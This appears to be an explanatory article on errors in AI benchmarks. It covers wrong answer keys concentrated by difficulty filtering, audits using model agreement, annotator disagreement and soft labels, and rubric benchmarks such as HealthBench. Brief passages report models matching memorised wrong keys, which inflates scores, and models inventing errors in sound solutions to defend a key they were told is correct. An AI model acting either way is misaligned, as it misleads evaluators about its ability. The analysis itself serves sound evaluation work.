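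The final count was higher, at 42% of the 350 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. In the corrected version of June 2026, Epoch AI fixed 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The 50 hardest problems had a slightly lower error rate than the other 300 (38% compared with 43%), but their errors were harder to fix. Epoch AI removed seven of the 19 faulty problems in that group, compared with five of 128 in the easier tiers.

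A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. A reviewer reading someone else's solution can easily miss a mistake in work that long, which is probably why the earlier estimate was so low. By 2026 models could solve many of the problems, so the reviewers had independent answers to compare with the keys.

### Why hard benchmarks collect errors

As the GPQA example showed, keeping only the questions that people miss raises the share of wrong answer keys, and keeping only those that models miss can raise it much further.

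Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them (5%) have wrong keys. The models solve 90% of the 950 sound questions, so they fail 95. They also "fail" all 50 questions with wrong keys, because their answers don't match. The developer keeps 145 questions, of which 50, or about 34%, have wrong keys. In general,

share of wrong keys after filtering = e(1 − m) ÷ [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)(1 − s)]

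where e is the share of submitted keys that are wrong, s is the share of sound questions that the models answer correctly, and m is the share of wrong keys that their answers happen to match. In the example, m is zero. The filter is most damaging when the models are strong, because they leave so few sound questions behind.

The same formula gives the share of a model's failures that are due to errors in the test. The table assumes that the model never matches a wrong key.

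| Wrong keys in the test | Failures due to wrong keys if the model solves 50% of sound questions | If it solves 90% | If it solves 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 34% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 72% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 85% |

A test can therefore become less informative as models improve, even if its questions stay the same. When models still make many genuine mistakes, faulty questions account for only a small share of their failures. *KLEAR* (2026), which presents a Korean benchmark, classified 5,808 incorrect responses and attributed 342 of them (6%) to defective questions.

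*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured the filtering effect on photographs. People have relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images twice, and according to the more recent relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Guo ran 66 classifiers on all the images and found 1,892 on which every classifier disagreed with the original label. Of the 1,833 with a clear new annotation, 61% had a wrong label. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects that a classifier could reasonably have named. Only 11% were suitable for a hard test, because they showed a single, correctly labelled object that none of the classifiers could identify.

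Each time a stricter filter halved the number of remaining images, their label error rate rose by a factor of about 1.4. Guo also ranked the images by the classifiers' confidence in the stored label, a standard way to find label errors. Of the images with the lowest confidence, 58% were mislabeled, so filtering for difficulty finds label errors about as well as a method designed to find them.

Published tests show that filtering doesn't always end this badly. ImageNet-Hard was built from images that a model got wrong, and 2,280 with debatable labels were then removed, but 32% of its ImageNet photographs still have no correct label. ImageNet-A also began with images that a model got wrong, and people then picked out clear pictures of single objects. An annotator who labelled a sample blind found 10% of its labels wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. Human selection may not be the only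 reason, because ImageNet-A's filter let the model choose among only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and Guo found that restricting the choices in this way makes a filter collect fewer errors.

### What wrong keys do to a score

With e, s and m as before, a model's score is

score = (1 − e)s + em

If 10% of the keys are wrong and a model solves 90% of the questions with correct keys but matches only 5% of the wrong keys, it scores 81% + 0.5%, or 81.5%. A model that answered every question correctly would score 90%.

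A model may match a wrong key by guessing or by making the same mistake as the question's writer, as Qwen3-8B in effect did when it answered 12. It may also have seen the test during training and memorised the wrong keys along with the right ones.

Memorisation can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model solves only 86% of the sound questions but has memorised part of the test and matches 60% of the wrong keys. It scores 77.4% + 6%, or 83.4%, and beats the better model by almost two points. For this to happen, the gap between the models in m must be more than (1 − e) ÷ e times the gap in s. That factor is 49 when 2% of keys are wrong and 9 when 10% are. FrontierMath has errors in 42% of its problems, and if every error meant a wrong key, the factor would be only 1.4.

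Wrong keys can also help to reveal memorisation. A model that works out its own answers is unlikely to produce an arbitrary number typed by mistake, so frequent matches with these keys suggest that it has seen them. FrontierMath would suit such a test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI has the problems and solutions it commissioned, except for a planned set of 50 problems for which it would receive no solutions. If OpenAI's models matched the old wrong keys much more often on the other problems than on those 50, memorisation would be a likely explanation.

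### Do rankings usually hold?

So far, correcting keys has usually changed scores more than rankings. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested models on 3,076 questions from four medical question sets and used a newer model to check the keys to the most troublesome ones. Removing the 125 questions whose keys the newer model faulted didn't change the order of the 12 models in the main comparison. Guo rescored models on the ImageNet photographs in ImageNet-Hard, using the objects people had found in each picture. The best model's accuracy changed by one percentage point, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places.

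The formula helps explain this. If models match the wrong keys at about the same rate, the errors change all their scores in much the same way. In the extreme case, if every model fails a question, they all lose one mark and the question can't affect their order.

The medical comparison was an easy test, however, because the models differed so much. On one set their scores ran from 67.5% to 94.7%, too wide a gap for a few dozen wrong keys to close. The top four models were too close for the researchers to separate.

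Even with perfect keys, a test often cannot show which of two models with similar scores is better, because it contains only a sample of the questions its makers could have asked. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 14 benchmarks for this chance variation and found that 12 had more than one model in the leading group. On SWE-bench Verified, 13 of the 173 models were in that group. If two of them swap places after the keys are corrected, that is weak evidence that the errors had put the worse model ahead.

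Errors can still decide a close comparison. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues audited ten widely used test sets in 2021 and found that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and that a few percent more could change which of two models scored higher. Changing the program that grades the answers also reordered the leading models on Omni-MATH-2. Wrong keys are unlikely to overturn a 20-point lead, but a claim that a model has reached 90%, or that it leads by one point, needs evidence that somebody has checked the keys.

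### Using model agreement to find wrong keys

Rechecking thousands of questions by hand is expensive, so auditors often start with those where models agree with one another but not with the key. In a December 2026 preprint, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. EconoTimes reports that on 69 of the questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key.

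The key was wrong in 63 of these cases, and the other six remain unresolved. MMLU-Redux, the expert review by Gema and colleagues, had already corrected 34 of the 63, and Yue and Vance identified the other 29. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option for the second.

One of the questions asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone in the United States imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the key, both fall. The 12 models correctly answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The purchase raises consumption by as much as it lowers net exports, so the two changes cancel out.

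Unanimous disagreement was thus a very reliable sign of a wrong key in MMLU, but it missed most wrong keys. The questions included 85 whose keys MMLU-Redux had corrected, and all 12 models' answers differed from the original key on only 34 of these, or 40%. If unanimous disagreement catches the same share of wrong keys across all the questions, the 63 it found imply a total of about 158, or 2.9% of the questions.

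Nananukul and Kejriwal's audit produced less certain results. All 12 models in their comparison were marked wrong on the same 107 questions, and at least eight models chose the same answer on 94 of these. The researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 to examine the keys to those 107 questions and to 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. It found fault with 65 of the 107 keys (61%) and 60 of the 445 (13%).

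The model classified most of these 125 keys as ambiguous, 22 as wrong and three as outdated. Many of the universally failed questions come from PubMedQA, whose answers must be "yes", "no" or "maybe", and a study with a qualified finding could reasonably count as either "yes" or "maybe". No clinician judged the disputed keys, so the 125 are candidates for review and not confirmed errors.

### When the models agree and the key is right

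Models from different companies share many mistakes, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation that a key is wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. On 134 questions (8.9%), every readable answer was the same option, and it differed from the key. When two of the models were both wrong by the key, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the answers between questions. Some of this overlap comes from wrong keys, since two models that are both right will agree against a wrong key, and the rest comes from shared mistakes.

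Researchers took the answer key for the environmental science problems from a textbook and ran 16 model configurations three times each on every problem. On a problem about effective gravity, 27 of the 48 runs returned the same wrong value. A key built by majority vote would have made that value the ground truth.

*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight answers to each medical question, apparently all from the same model. On three question sets, between 13.4% and 22.3% of the unanimous answers were wrong according to the key. On the much harder MedXpertQA, 29% of the questions produced a unanimous answer, and 79% of those answers were wrong according to the key. An auditor who replaced the key's answer whenever all eight agreed on a different one would have changed it for 23% of MedXpertQA questions.

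The difficulty of the questions explains much of the contrast with MMLU. Let a be the chance that the models all agree on an answer other than the key's when the key is wrong, and b the chance that they do so when the key is right. Then

probability that the key is wrong = ea ÷ [ea + (1 − e)b]

If 3% of keys are wrong and the models unanimously disagree with 40% of those, as in the MMLU audit, the chance that a disputed key is wrong depends on how often the models also disagree with correct keys. It is 93% if they unanimously disagree with one correct key in a thousand, but only 20% if they do so with one in twenty. MMLU is easy for current models, so they rarely all miss a question whose key is correct. Before using model agreement on a harder test, auditors should look up the answers to a sample of the disputed questions to estimate how often the key is wrong.

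Auditors can also look for evidence that the models didn't supply. *Unanimously Wrong* searched for material that contradicted each unanimous answer, then asked the question again with that material included. Between 14.0% and 26.5% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones. A changed answer is therefore a useful warning that the original may be wrong, but most of the wrong answers did not change.

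A model that checks an answer key should answer the question before it sees the key. Yeadon and colleagues had seven models look for errors in worked solutions to HLE physics questions. When given a wrong answer described as known to be correct, the models reported errors in sound solutions 58 percentage points more often than when given the true answer. In 82.9% of the new reports, they placed the supposed error in a step in the middle of the working. A model that starts from a wrong key may therefore give a detailed and convincing defence of it.

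Audits based on disagreement also miss any wrong key that the models match. Their corrections therefore tend to raise models' scores, even if other errors in the test inflate those scores. Models also overlook errors when they inspect labels directly. Two models that Guo used as judges found wrong labels on 4.0% of ImageNet-A's images, while the human annotator found 10%.

The best remedy is to have people also check a random sample of questions, including ones that every model appears to get right. If experts answer 200 randomly chosen questions blind and find six wrong keys, the developer can estimate an error rate of about 3% without relying on any model's answers. Few developers publish such an estimate. Epoch AI has started to review other organisations' tests, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, says its Benchmark Reviews aim to be a consistent source of information on benchmark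 quality. Guo asks developers to report scores on the corrected labels beside the original scores, which would let readers see how much of a new record came from the model and how much from the corrections.

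## When competent annotators disagree

Correcting a wrong answer key requires a right answer, which some labelling tasks don't have because careful people who understand the brief still choose different labels. One annotator reads "People like you should not be allowed to vote" as contempt, and another reads it as a heated political complaint. Plank (2022) named this "human label variation" in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, avoiding the word "disagreement" because it implies that two views can't both hold. The term excludes errors caused by inattention.

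### The case against a single gold label

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked crowd workers which relation a medical sentence expresses between two highlighted terms. One sentence links gadolinium agents, given to patients with kidney failure, to a disease called nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some annotators chose "cause" and others chose "side effect", and the wording supports both.

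Another sentence describes how DDT controlled the insects that spread typhus when antibiotics were scarce. A reader can infer from it, with some effort, that antibiotics treat typhus, but annotators disagreed about whether it expresses that relation. They all agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus does. The amount of disagreement therefore shows how clearly a sentence expresses a relation, and a majority label discards that information.

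Aroyo and Welty also doubt that detailed guidelines help. One set of guidelines told annotators to assume that geographic relations never change, so they had to treat "Monica Lewinsky came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" as placing Lewinsky in the capital. Such rules raise agreement without improving the labels. Experts weren't clearly better than the crowd. They agreed with one another on only 30% of the sentences, and they often marked a relation because they knew it was true, even when the sentence didn't express it.

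Aroyo and Welty go too far when they claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative. Their annotators disagreed about what a sentence expresses, not about facts like whether antibiotics treat typhus.

Plank claims, more narrowly, that a single gold label suits questions like "Does this image contain a bird?" but often not ones like "Is this comment toxic?" Plank also noticed that most papers proposing ways to learn from annotators' differences still scored their models against one gold label. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), who reviewed annotation research from 2020 to 2025, call the habit of treating disagreement as noise a "consensus trap".

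Perspectivism is the view that ground truth should preserve annotators' differing judgements. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish a weak form, which collects many labels and may still combine them into one, from a strong form, which keeps them all through training or evaluation. They point to a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images and no radiologist agreed with the majority on more than 89% of the images. They conclude that the majority labels represented few of the radiologists well.

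The radiology example is weak. If 13 radiologists were each right 85% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right on more than 99% of images, but each radiologist would agree with the majority only about 85% of the time. Patients need a correct diagnosis, whether or not it represents the radiologists' views. The argument is much stronger for toxicity labels, which are partly meant to capture people's reactions.

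### Do more labels settle the disagreement?

If disagreement is only noise, collecting more labels should reveal a single answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested this in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, using natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Fifty raters judged each of about 500 sentence pairs by moving a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true".

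For each pair, the researchers set aside ten ratings and fitted the rest with both a single bell curve and a mixture that could have several peaks. They then checked which model better predicted the ratings they had set aside. Random carelessness would widen a single peak, but a real division of opinion should produce a second peak that reappears in those ratings. About 20% of pairs had a substantial second peak. In one case, raters disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful. Most pairs had only one peak, so a single answer was often reasonable.

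Missing context doesn't seem to explain the divisions. In a further experiment, raters judged single words, sentences, or a sentence after a whole paragraph. The average variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring, which may account for some of the increase. But the evidence for separate peaks in the ratings was also stronger for sentences and paragraphs than for words, and tiredness alone shouldn't cause that.

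In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 items from two inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI. Only three of the five original annotators had agreed on each item. The new majority label differed from the old gold label on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items.

Two of their items show different reasons for distrusting a three-to-two vote. In one, annotators judged whether a woman on a bench wearing headphones is listening to music. The old gold label was that she definitely is, but 93 of the 100 new annotators answered that they couldn't tell from the description, so five labels were too few. In the other, annotators judged whether a person gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety". The new annotators split 50 to 50, so collecting more labels won't produce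 a meaningful majority.

Close splits make majority labels unstable. If 60% of suitable annotators would call a comment toxic, a random five of them will return a majority for "not toxic" 32% of the time, and a random 15 will do so 21% of the time. Even with 100 labels per item, a second group's majority matched the first group's on only 86% of a sample of the MNLI items. For contested items, the spread of opinion is easier to reproduce than the majority label. On a scale where 0 means identical, the two groups' label distributions were 0.07 apart on average, while no language model tested in 2020 came closer than 0.31 to the human distribution.

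### A label as a measurement

Chew and colleagues treat a label as a measurement, as psychologists treat a test score. For annotator i, item j and occasion t,

label = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ_j is the item's true value, and the other terms are the three parts of labelling error introduced earlier: item difficulty (β_j), the annotator's lasting tendency (ρ_i) and momentary error (σ_ijt). Because labels are categories, the sum stands for how strongly the annotator leans towards the correct one:

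P(correct label) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−sum))

A sum of 2 gives an 88% chance of a correct label. If an ambiguous item lowers the sum by 1.5, the chance falls to 62%. If the annotator's carelessness lowers it by another 0.5, the chance falls to 50%.

This version assumes one truth for everybody. In the other version, each annotator has an individual truth:

μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

Here, μ_j is the shared reading of the item, and δ_ij is the annotator's stable departure from it. Someone who always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive makes a mistake if they accidentally click "not offensive", but not if they label it offensive.

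The choice between these versions affects how a developer should spend money. If there is one truth, the money is best spent on clearer items and instructions. If there are several, it is better spent on recruiting more annotators, recording who they are and keeping their separate labels.

### Testing the two versions on VariErr

A single round of labels can't show whether an unusual label was deliberate or a mistake, so annotators have to review their answers. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 of the MNLI items that Nie and colleagues had relabelled. The annotators chose one or more labels per item and explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

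Chew and colleagues first counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus. The odds of error were nine times as high on ambiguous items. But they had identified ambiguous items from the annotations themselves, so some link between ambiguity and error was bound to appear.

The researchers then counted a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it. By this measure, ambiguity was associated with about one-third lower odds of error. Annotators mostly stood by their labels on the items they had disagreed about, which is the study's best evidence for individual truths. They also differed greatly in how often they rejected their own labels, though this may only mean that some people are quicker to admit a mistake.

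To choose between the versions, Chew and colleagues modelled whether one annotator, acting as judge, accepts a label that an annotator (the labeller) gave:

log-odds of acceptance = constant + labeller + judge + item + labeller–judge pair

If there is one truth, differences between items should dominate, because some items confuse everyone. If there are individual truths, differences between labellers and between pairs should dominate, because like-minded people accept each other's labels. The estimated variances were:

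| Source of variation | Variance | Share of these four |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 | 49% |
| Item | 0.94 | 40% |
| Labeller–judge pair | 0.23 | 10% |
| Labeller | 0.02 | 1% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better. By their own criterion, though, the result is mixed, because items account for four times as much variance as pairs. The large judge effect may mean only that some people are stricter reviewers. In four of the 16 pairings, annotators judged their own labels, so part of the pair effect could come from people favouring their own work.

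These estimates are rough because there were only four annotators, and the items came from a set already known to divide people. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two annotators may agree because they share a bad shortcut, and they call the test "evidence toward, not a proof of" human label variation. The test is still useful to developers, who can run it before deciding whether to combine labels.

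### Soft labels and how to score them

A soft label keeps the annotators' answers as proportions. If six of ten annotators call a comment toxic, its soft label is 60% toxic and 40% not toxic. The simplest way to train on soft labels is to include the comment ten times, labelled "toxic" six times and "not toxic" four times. The training loss is then lowest when the model gives "toxic" a probability of 60%, whereas training on a single gold label of "toxic" keeps pushing that probability towards 100%.

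A common way to score such predictions is the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the predicted proportions q and the annotators' proportions p:

Brier score = (q_toxic − p_toxic)² + (q_not − p_not)²

A model that is certain the comment is toxic scores (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32, and one that predicts 60/40 gets a perfect score of 0. Both count as correct when graded against the gold label.

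| Prediction for "toxic" | By the gold label | Brier score | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | right | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| 60% | right | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | wrong | 0.08 | 0.4 |

Scoring against the gold label credits only the model that is certain, even though the model that predicts 40% is closer to the annotators' judgments.

Manhattan distance adds up the gaps without squaring them. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) used it in a competition on learning from disagreement, in place of cross-entropy, which has some counterintuitive properties. On the 60/40 comment, cross-entropy gives a perfect prediction a score of 0.67 instead of 0 and gives the certain model an infinite penalty.

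For ordered scales, the competition used Wasserstein distance, which also reflects how far apart the labels are. If every annotator rates a reply 1 out of 6 for sarcasm, a model that answers 2 is off by 1 and a model that answers 6 is off by 5. Manhattan distance would be the same for both answers.

Competitors could also predict each annotator's label. Four annotators rated how similar "Have you seen an alien craft?" is to "Have you ever seen an alien?" on a scale from −5 to 5, and gave −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average, 1.25, is more than two points from every rating. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) showed language models examples of an annotator's earlier labels and had them predict that person's new ones. Combining these predictions gave competitive soft labels.

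Soft labels from small panels are imprecise. If the true split is 60/40, a model that predicts it exactly will have an average Brier score of 0.096 against the soft labels from five random annotators, and 0.005 against those from 100. Aroyo and Welty found that the overall distribution of their workers' labels stabilized at about 15 workers per sentence, but the number needed will vary by task.

Language models can't yet replace these panels. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 13 models disagreed with one another much more on texts that divided people, and their average agreement with a human coder fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. However, *STABLEVAL* (2026) cites studies in which models often failed to capture the pattern of human disagreement, especially on tasks that required emotional or contextual understanding. *Beyond Hard Labels*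 (2026) calls the match found in earlier work partial. A developer could therefore use disagreement between models to choose which items need more human labels, but shouldn't use it as the soft label.

### Separate scores for agreed and disputed questions

A developer doesn't have to use soft labels for everything. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) tested models that process video and text on 300 TikTok posts related to a 2024 state election in Saxony, Germany. Annotators had answered five yes-or-no questions about each post. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.81 on whether a post was political and 0.74 on whether it concerned Saxony, but only 0.48 on whether it was intolerant, and 0.55 and 0.38 on two questions about kinds of entertainment.

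The researchers used majority labels for the two questions with an alpha of at least 0.667, and soft labels for the other three. On the two questions with majority labels, the largest models were best or nearly best in their families. On intolerance, medium-sized models came closer to the annotators. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had a Brier score of 0.17, against 0.31 for the 27-billion version, and the 7-billion Qwen 2.5 VL scored 0.12, against 0.20 for the 72-billion version. Medium-sized models weren't always better, though, since the largest Qwen did best on both entertainment questions.

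Ruiz and colleagues describe a Brier score that uses only the probability of "yes", so a program that answered 50% every time could never score worse than 0.25. On the entertainment questions, 11 of the 12 model scores were 0.25 or higher. The models therefore predicted these opinions poorly, whatever their size. One possible reason is that the researchers took each probability from five runs of the model, and a confident model gives the same answer in all five.

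Splitting the test by question is also crude, because annotators will agree about some posts even when the question is generally disputed, and disagree about others even when it generally isn't. With enough annotators per post, a developer could split the test item by item.

### Telling variation from error

The main objection to keeping all disagreement is that it also keeps careless and mistaken labels. If 10% of annotators click at random, a comment that nobody finds toxic gets a soft label of 5% toxic, and a model scores better if it reproduces the random clicks. If 40% of annotators believe that Nixon took the country off gold in 1933, a 60/40 soft label accurately records a common mistake. Cabitza and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem.

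Developers can use gold items to catch careless annotators if they choose items that people agree on. Nie and colleagues used items on which more than 95% of 50 annotators had agreed. Candidates had to get five easy ones right, and about 40% failed. Later, roughly one item in ten was a hidden check. The researchers blocked anyone whose accuracy on these checks fell below 75%, but let annotators answer the contested items however they liked.

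To identify poor workers, Aroyo and Welty looked for people who consistently disagreed with the crowd and didn't generally agree with any other worker. They left out the least clear sentences to avoid unfairly penalising people who had worked on a confusing batch, and report that their measures were more than 90% effective. The second criterion protects a minority with several members in the pool, but a lone member could still look like someone clicking at random.

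In the second round of VariErr, annotators judged the labels from the first. In one item, newspaper preprints cost perhaps as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the question is whether they can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered yes, apparently after misreading the price, and later rejected that label, as did everyone else. Another answered that the two statements contradict each other and also changed their mind, but two of the other three thought that annotator's explanation made sense.

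Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still stands by their explanation for it. By this rule, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors. Keeping only the labels that annotators still stood by raised alpha, a measure of agreement between annotators, from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only the labels that most of the other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69. Items still had an average of 1.5 labels each without the self-rejected labels, so much of the variation remained after annotators reconsidered their explanations.

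This method takes a lot of annotator time. Each annotator spent about 41 hours on the two rounds, or roughly 20 minutes per item for all four combined. It also can't find a misconception that an annotator still holds, so factual questions need a source as well as a second look.

Cheaper methods were much less accurate. When the researchers ranked labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them, 42 of the top 100 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random 100. A developer who deleted the rarest labels would therefore have removed more valid labels than errors. GPT-4, an older model that was also given the explanations, found 46 errors in its top 100.

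### Whose views the annotators represent

A soft label reflects the judgments of the people who were asked, who may be quite unlike the people the system will affect. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recruited online workers in five English-speaking countries. The VariErr annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and one of the paper's authors. They were well suited to explaining fine distinctions of meaning, but they would poorly represent the readers of a news site.

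The choice of annotators can change even the majority label. Suppose 30% of a site's readers belong to a group that is often told it shouldn't vote. If 80% of that group and 40% of other readers find the comment about voting toxic, then 52% of all readers do. If only 10% of the annotators belong to the group, the expected share among annotators is 44%, and the gold label will probably be "not toxic".

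The developer can correct for this by giving each annotator from the group a weight of 3 and each of the others a weight of 0.78, which restores the 52%. But in a pool of 20, only two annotators would belong to the group, and if one changed their mind, the result would move by 15 percentage points. Recruiting more people from the group is much better than relying on two.

Deciding which groups matter is harder. In the 2025 competition, one team found that nationality and ethnicity helped its model most in predicting annotators' labels, but people from the same country still disagree. The developer also has to decide whether a filter should follow the views of all readers, the people whom comments target, or the moderators who enforce the site's rules. If the site has a written rule, as in the specimen brief, annotators only need to apply it, and whoever writes the rule decides whose views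 count.

Plank urges dataset builders to publish each annotator's labels separately, along with background information about the annotators where they can do so responsibly. A site could then reweight the labels to suit its own readers, which it can't do if the dataset records only a single label for each item, such as "toxic".

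## Open-ended prompts: several references, rubrics and preferences

Annotators who disagree about whether a comment is toxic still choose between the same two labels. The request "Write a message to my sister saying that I won't be coming to her wedding" has no fixed list of answers and no single correct response, for three reasons.

Many messages are equally good. The gold response quoted earlier offers dinner afterwards, but a message that offers good wishes instead would serve the sender just as well.

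The best message also depends on facts the prompt leaves out. If the sender is in hospital, the message should probably mention it. If the sisters haven't spoken for years, an offer of dinner may be unwelcome. There may be a best message for this sender, but nobody can write it without asking questions.

People also value different things. Two readers who know all the facts may still disagree about whether the sender owes the sister an explanation.

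More references or looser criteria can help when many answers are equally good, but they can't supply missing facts, which have to come from the user. Differences in values remain even when everyone has the facts, so a developer who adopts one standard favors some values over others.

### Several references

The simplest substitute for one gold response is a set of them. The developer asks several people to each write a message, stores all the messages as references, and has the scoring program compare each new response with every reference. The score should usually come from the closest match, because an average would favour a response that slightly resembles all the references over one that closely matches a single good one.

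The difficulty is covering enough of the good answers. Suppose good messages come in 20 equally common types and each reference writer picks a type at random. The chance that n references include the type of a given good response is

1 − 0.95^n

which is 23% for five references and 64% for 20. Someone has to write and check each of them. The references also don't show which parts matter, so a program can't tell that the refusal is essential and the dinner invitation isn't.

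TREC's annotators judge this directly by marking each claim in a medical answer as required, borderline (good to know but not needed), unnecessary or inappropriate. In the wedding message, the refusal would be required and the dinner invitation borderline.

### A rubric for the wedding message

A rubric turns such judgements into criteria that are written before anyone sees a response and scored separately. The small rubric below is used to score the gold response (the "dinner message") and this alternative: "I won't be at your wedding, and I wanted you to hear it from me. I hope it's a wonderful day for you both."

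| Criterion | Points | Dinner message | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| States clearly that the sender won't attend | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Shows affection for the sister | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Suggests another way to celebrate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Has fewer than 80 words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives a reason that the sender didn't supply | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | out of 10 | 10 | 9 |

The two messages share few words but score 100% and 90%, so the rubric accommodates varied wording much better than a single reference would. The remaining gap comes from a criterion that rewards dinner invitations, which reflects the rubric author's preference. A developer who considers the messages equally good should drop that criterion.

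Small changes in the wording of a criterion can matter a great deal. The dinner message includes "I've thought about it for a long time", which the sender never said. It loses no points for this because the last criterion penalises only invented reasons for staying away. If that criterion penalised any invented fact, the gold response would fall to 60%. "Shows affection" is also vague, and *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites older research on assessment which found that raters interpret vague criteria inconsistently or fall back on their overall impression.

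The rubric also works badly when the prompt leaves out relevant facts. A chatbot that replied "Do you want to give her a reason?" would get one point, for brevity, although asking may be the most useful thing it could do.

### HealthBench

The best-known rubric benchmark is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations, and a model must write the next reply in each. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the conversations were either synthetic or came from people trying to expose models' weaknesses, and OpenAI selected them for difficulty.

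The 262 physicians who wrote the criteria had practised in 60 countries. Their rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). Each criterion adds or subtracts points, and a reply's score is its total divided by the highest possible total. A set of 34 "consensus" criteria, such as whether a reply states an emergency referral clearly, applies across many conversations.

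A language model, GPT-4.1, grades the replies. To test it, OpenAI had physicians judge whether replies met the consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed the results, 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians, where 1 is perfect. Macro F1 combines precision and recall into one score for "met" and another for "not met", then averages the two. Agreement between the model and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as among physicians.

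That is a modest standard, because the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, most of which had only two graders. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people answering at random with that frequency would disagree on about 35% of cases. Corrected for chance, the physicians' agreement was just under 0.4. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a different model used as a grader scored 0.698 on the same F1 measure, and the physicians scored 0.672 when each was compared with the others.

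Differences in strictness between physicians explain little of this disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in the judgements to who was grading and 15.8% to which criterion they were applying. The other 81.8% depends on the particular case or on chance. Physicians disagreed most, on 30% of cases, about whether a reply included a request for the context it needed. Missing information or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, though the missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

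OpenAI also asked physicians to write replies, with and without a model's draft. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that unaided physicians scored lowest. Physicians who edited drafts from September 2024 models improved them. By April 2025, unedited replies from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians' replies. However, doctors don't normally write chat-style answers, and a short, sound reply can miss many items on a list of 11 criteria.

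The criteria also reflect where their authors work. In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge how well HealthBench suits Japan. The model classed 82% of the conversations as directly applicable but only 39% of the rubrics. The counts suggest that it judged each conversation's rubric as a whole, so a single criterion about, say, an American hotline may have disqualified the entire rubric.

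### HealthBench's successors in 2026

*ClinConsensus* has 2,500 Chinese cases with 30 criteria each. Physicians helped set a minimum number of criteria that a reply must meet to get any credit. This prevents a model from getting a respectable average with inadequate replies.

HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, has 525 conversations with clinicians and adjusts scores for length, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 (Becker's Physician Leadership, *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*). GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*). About a third of the conversations came from physicians looking for models' weaknesses, and OpenAI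 over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. The scores therefore don't show how often a model gives good advice in ordinary use.

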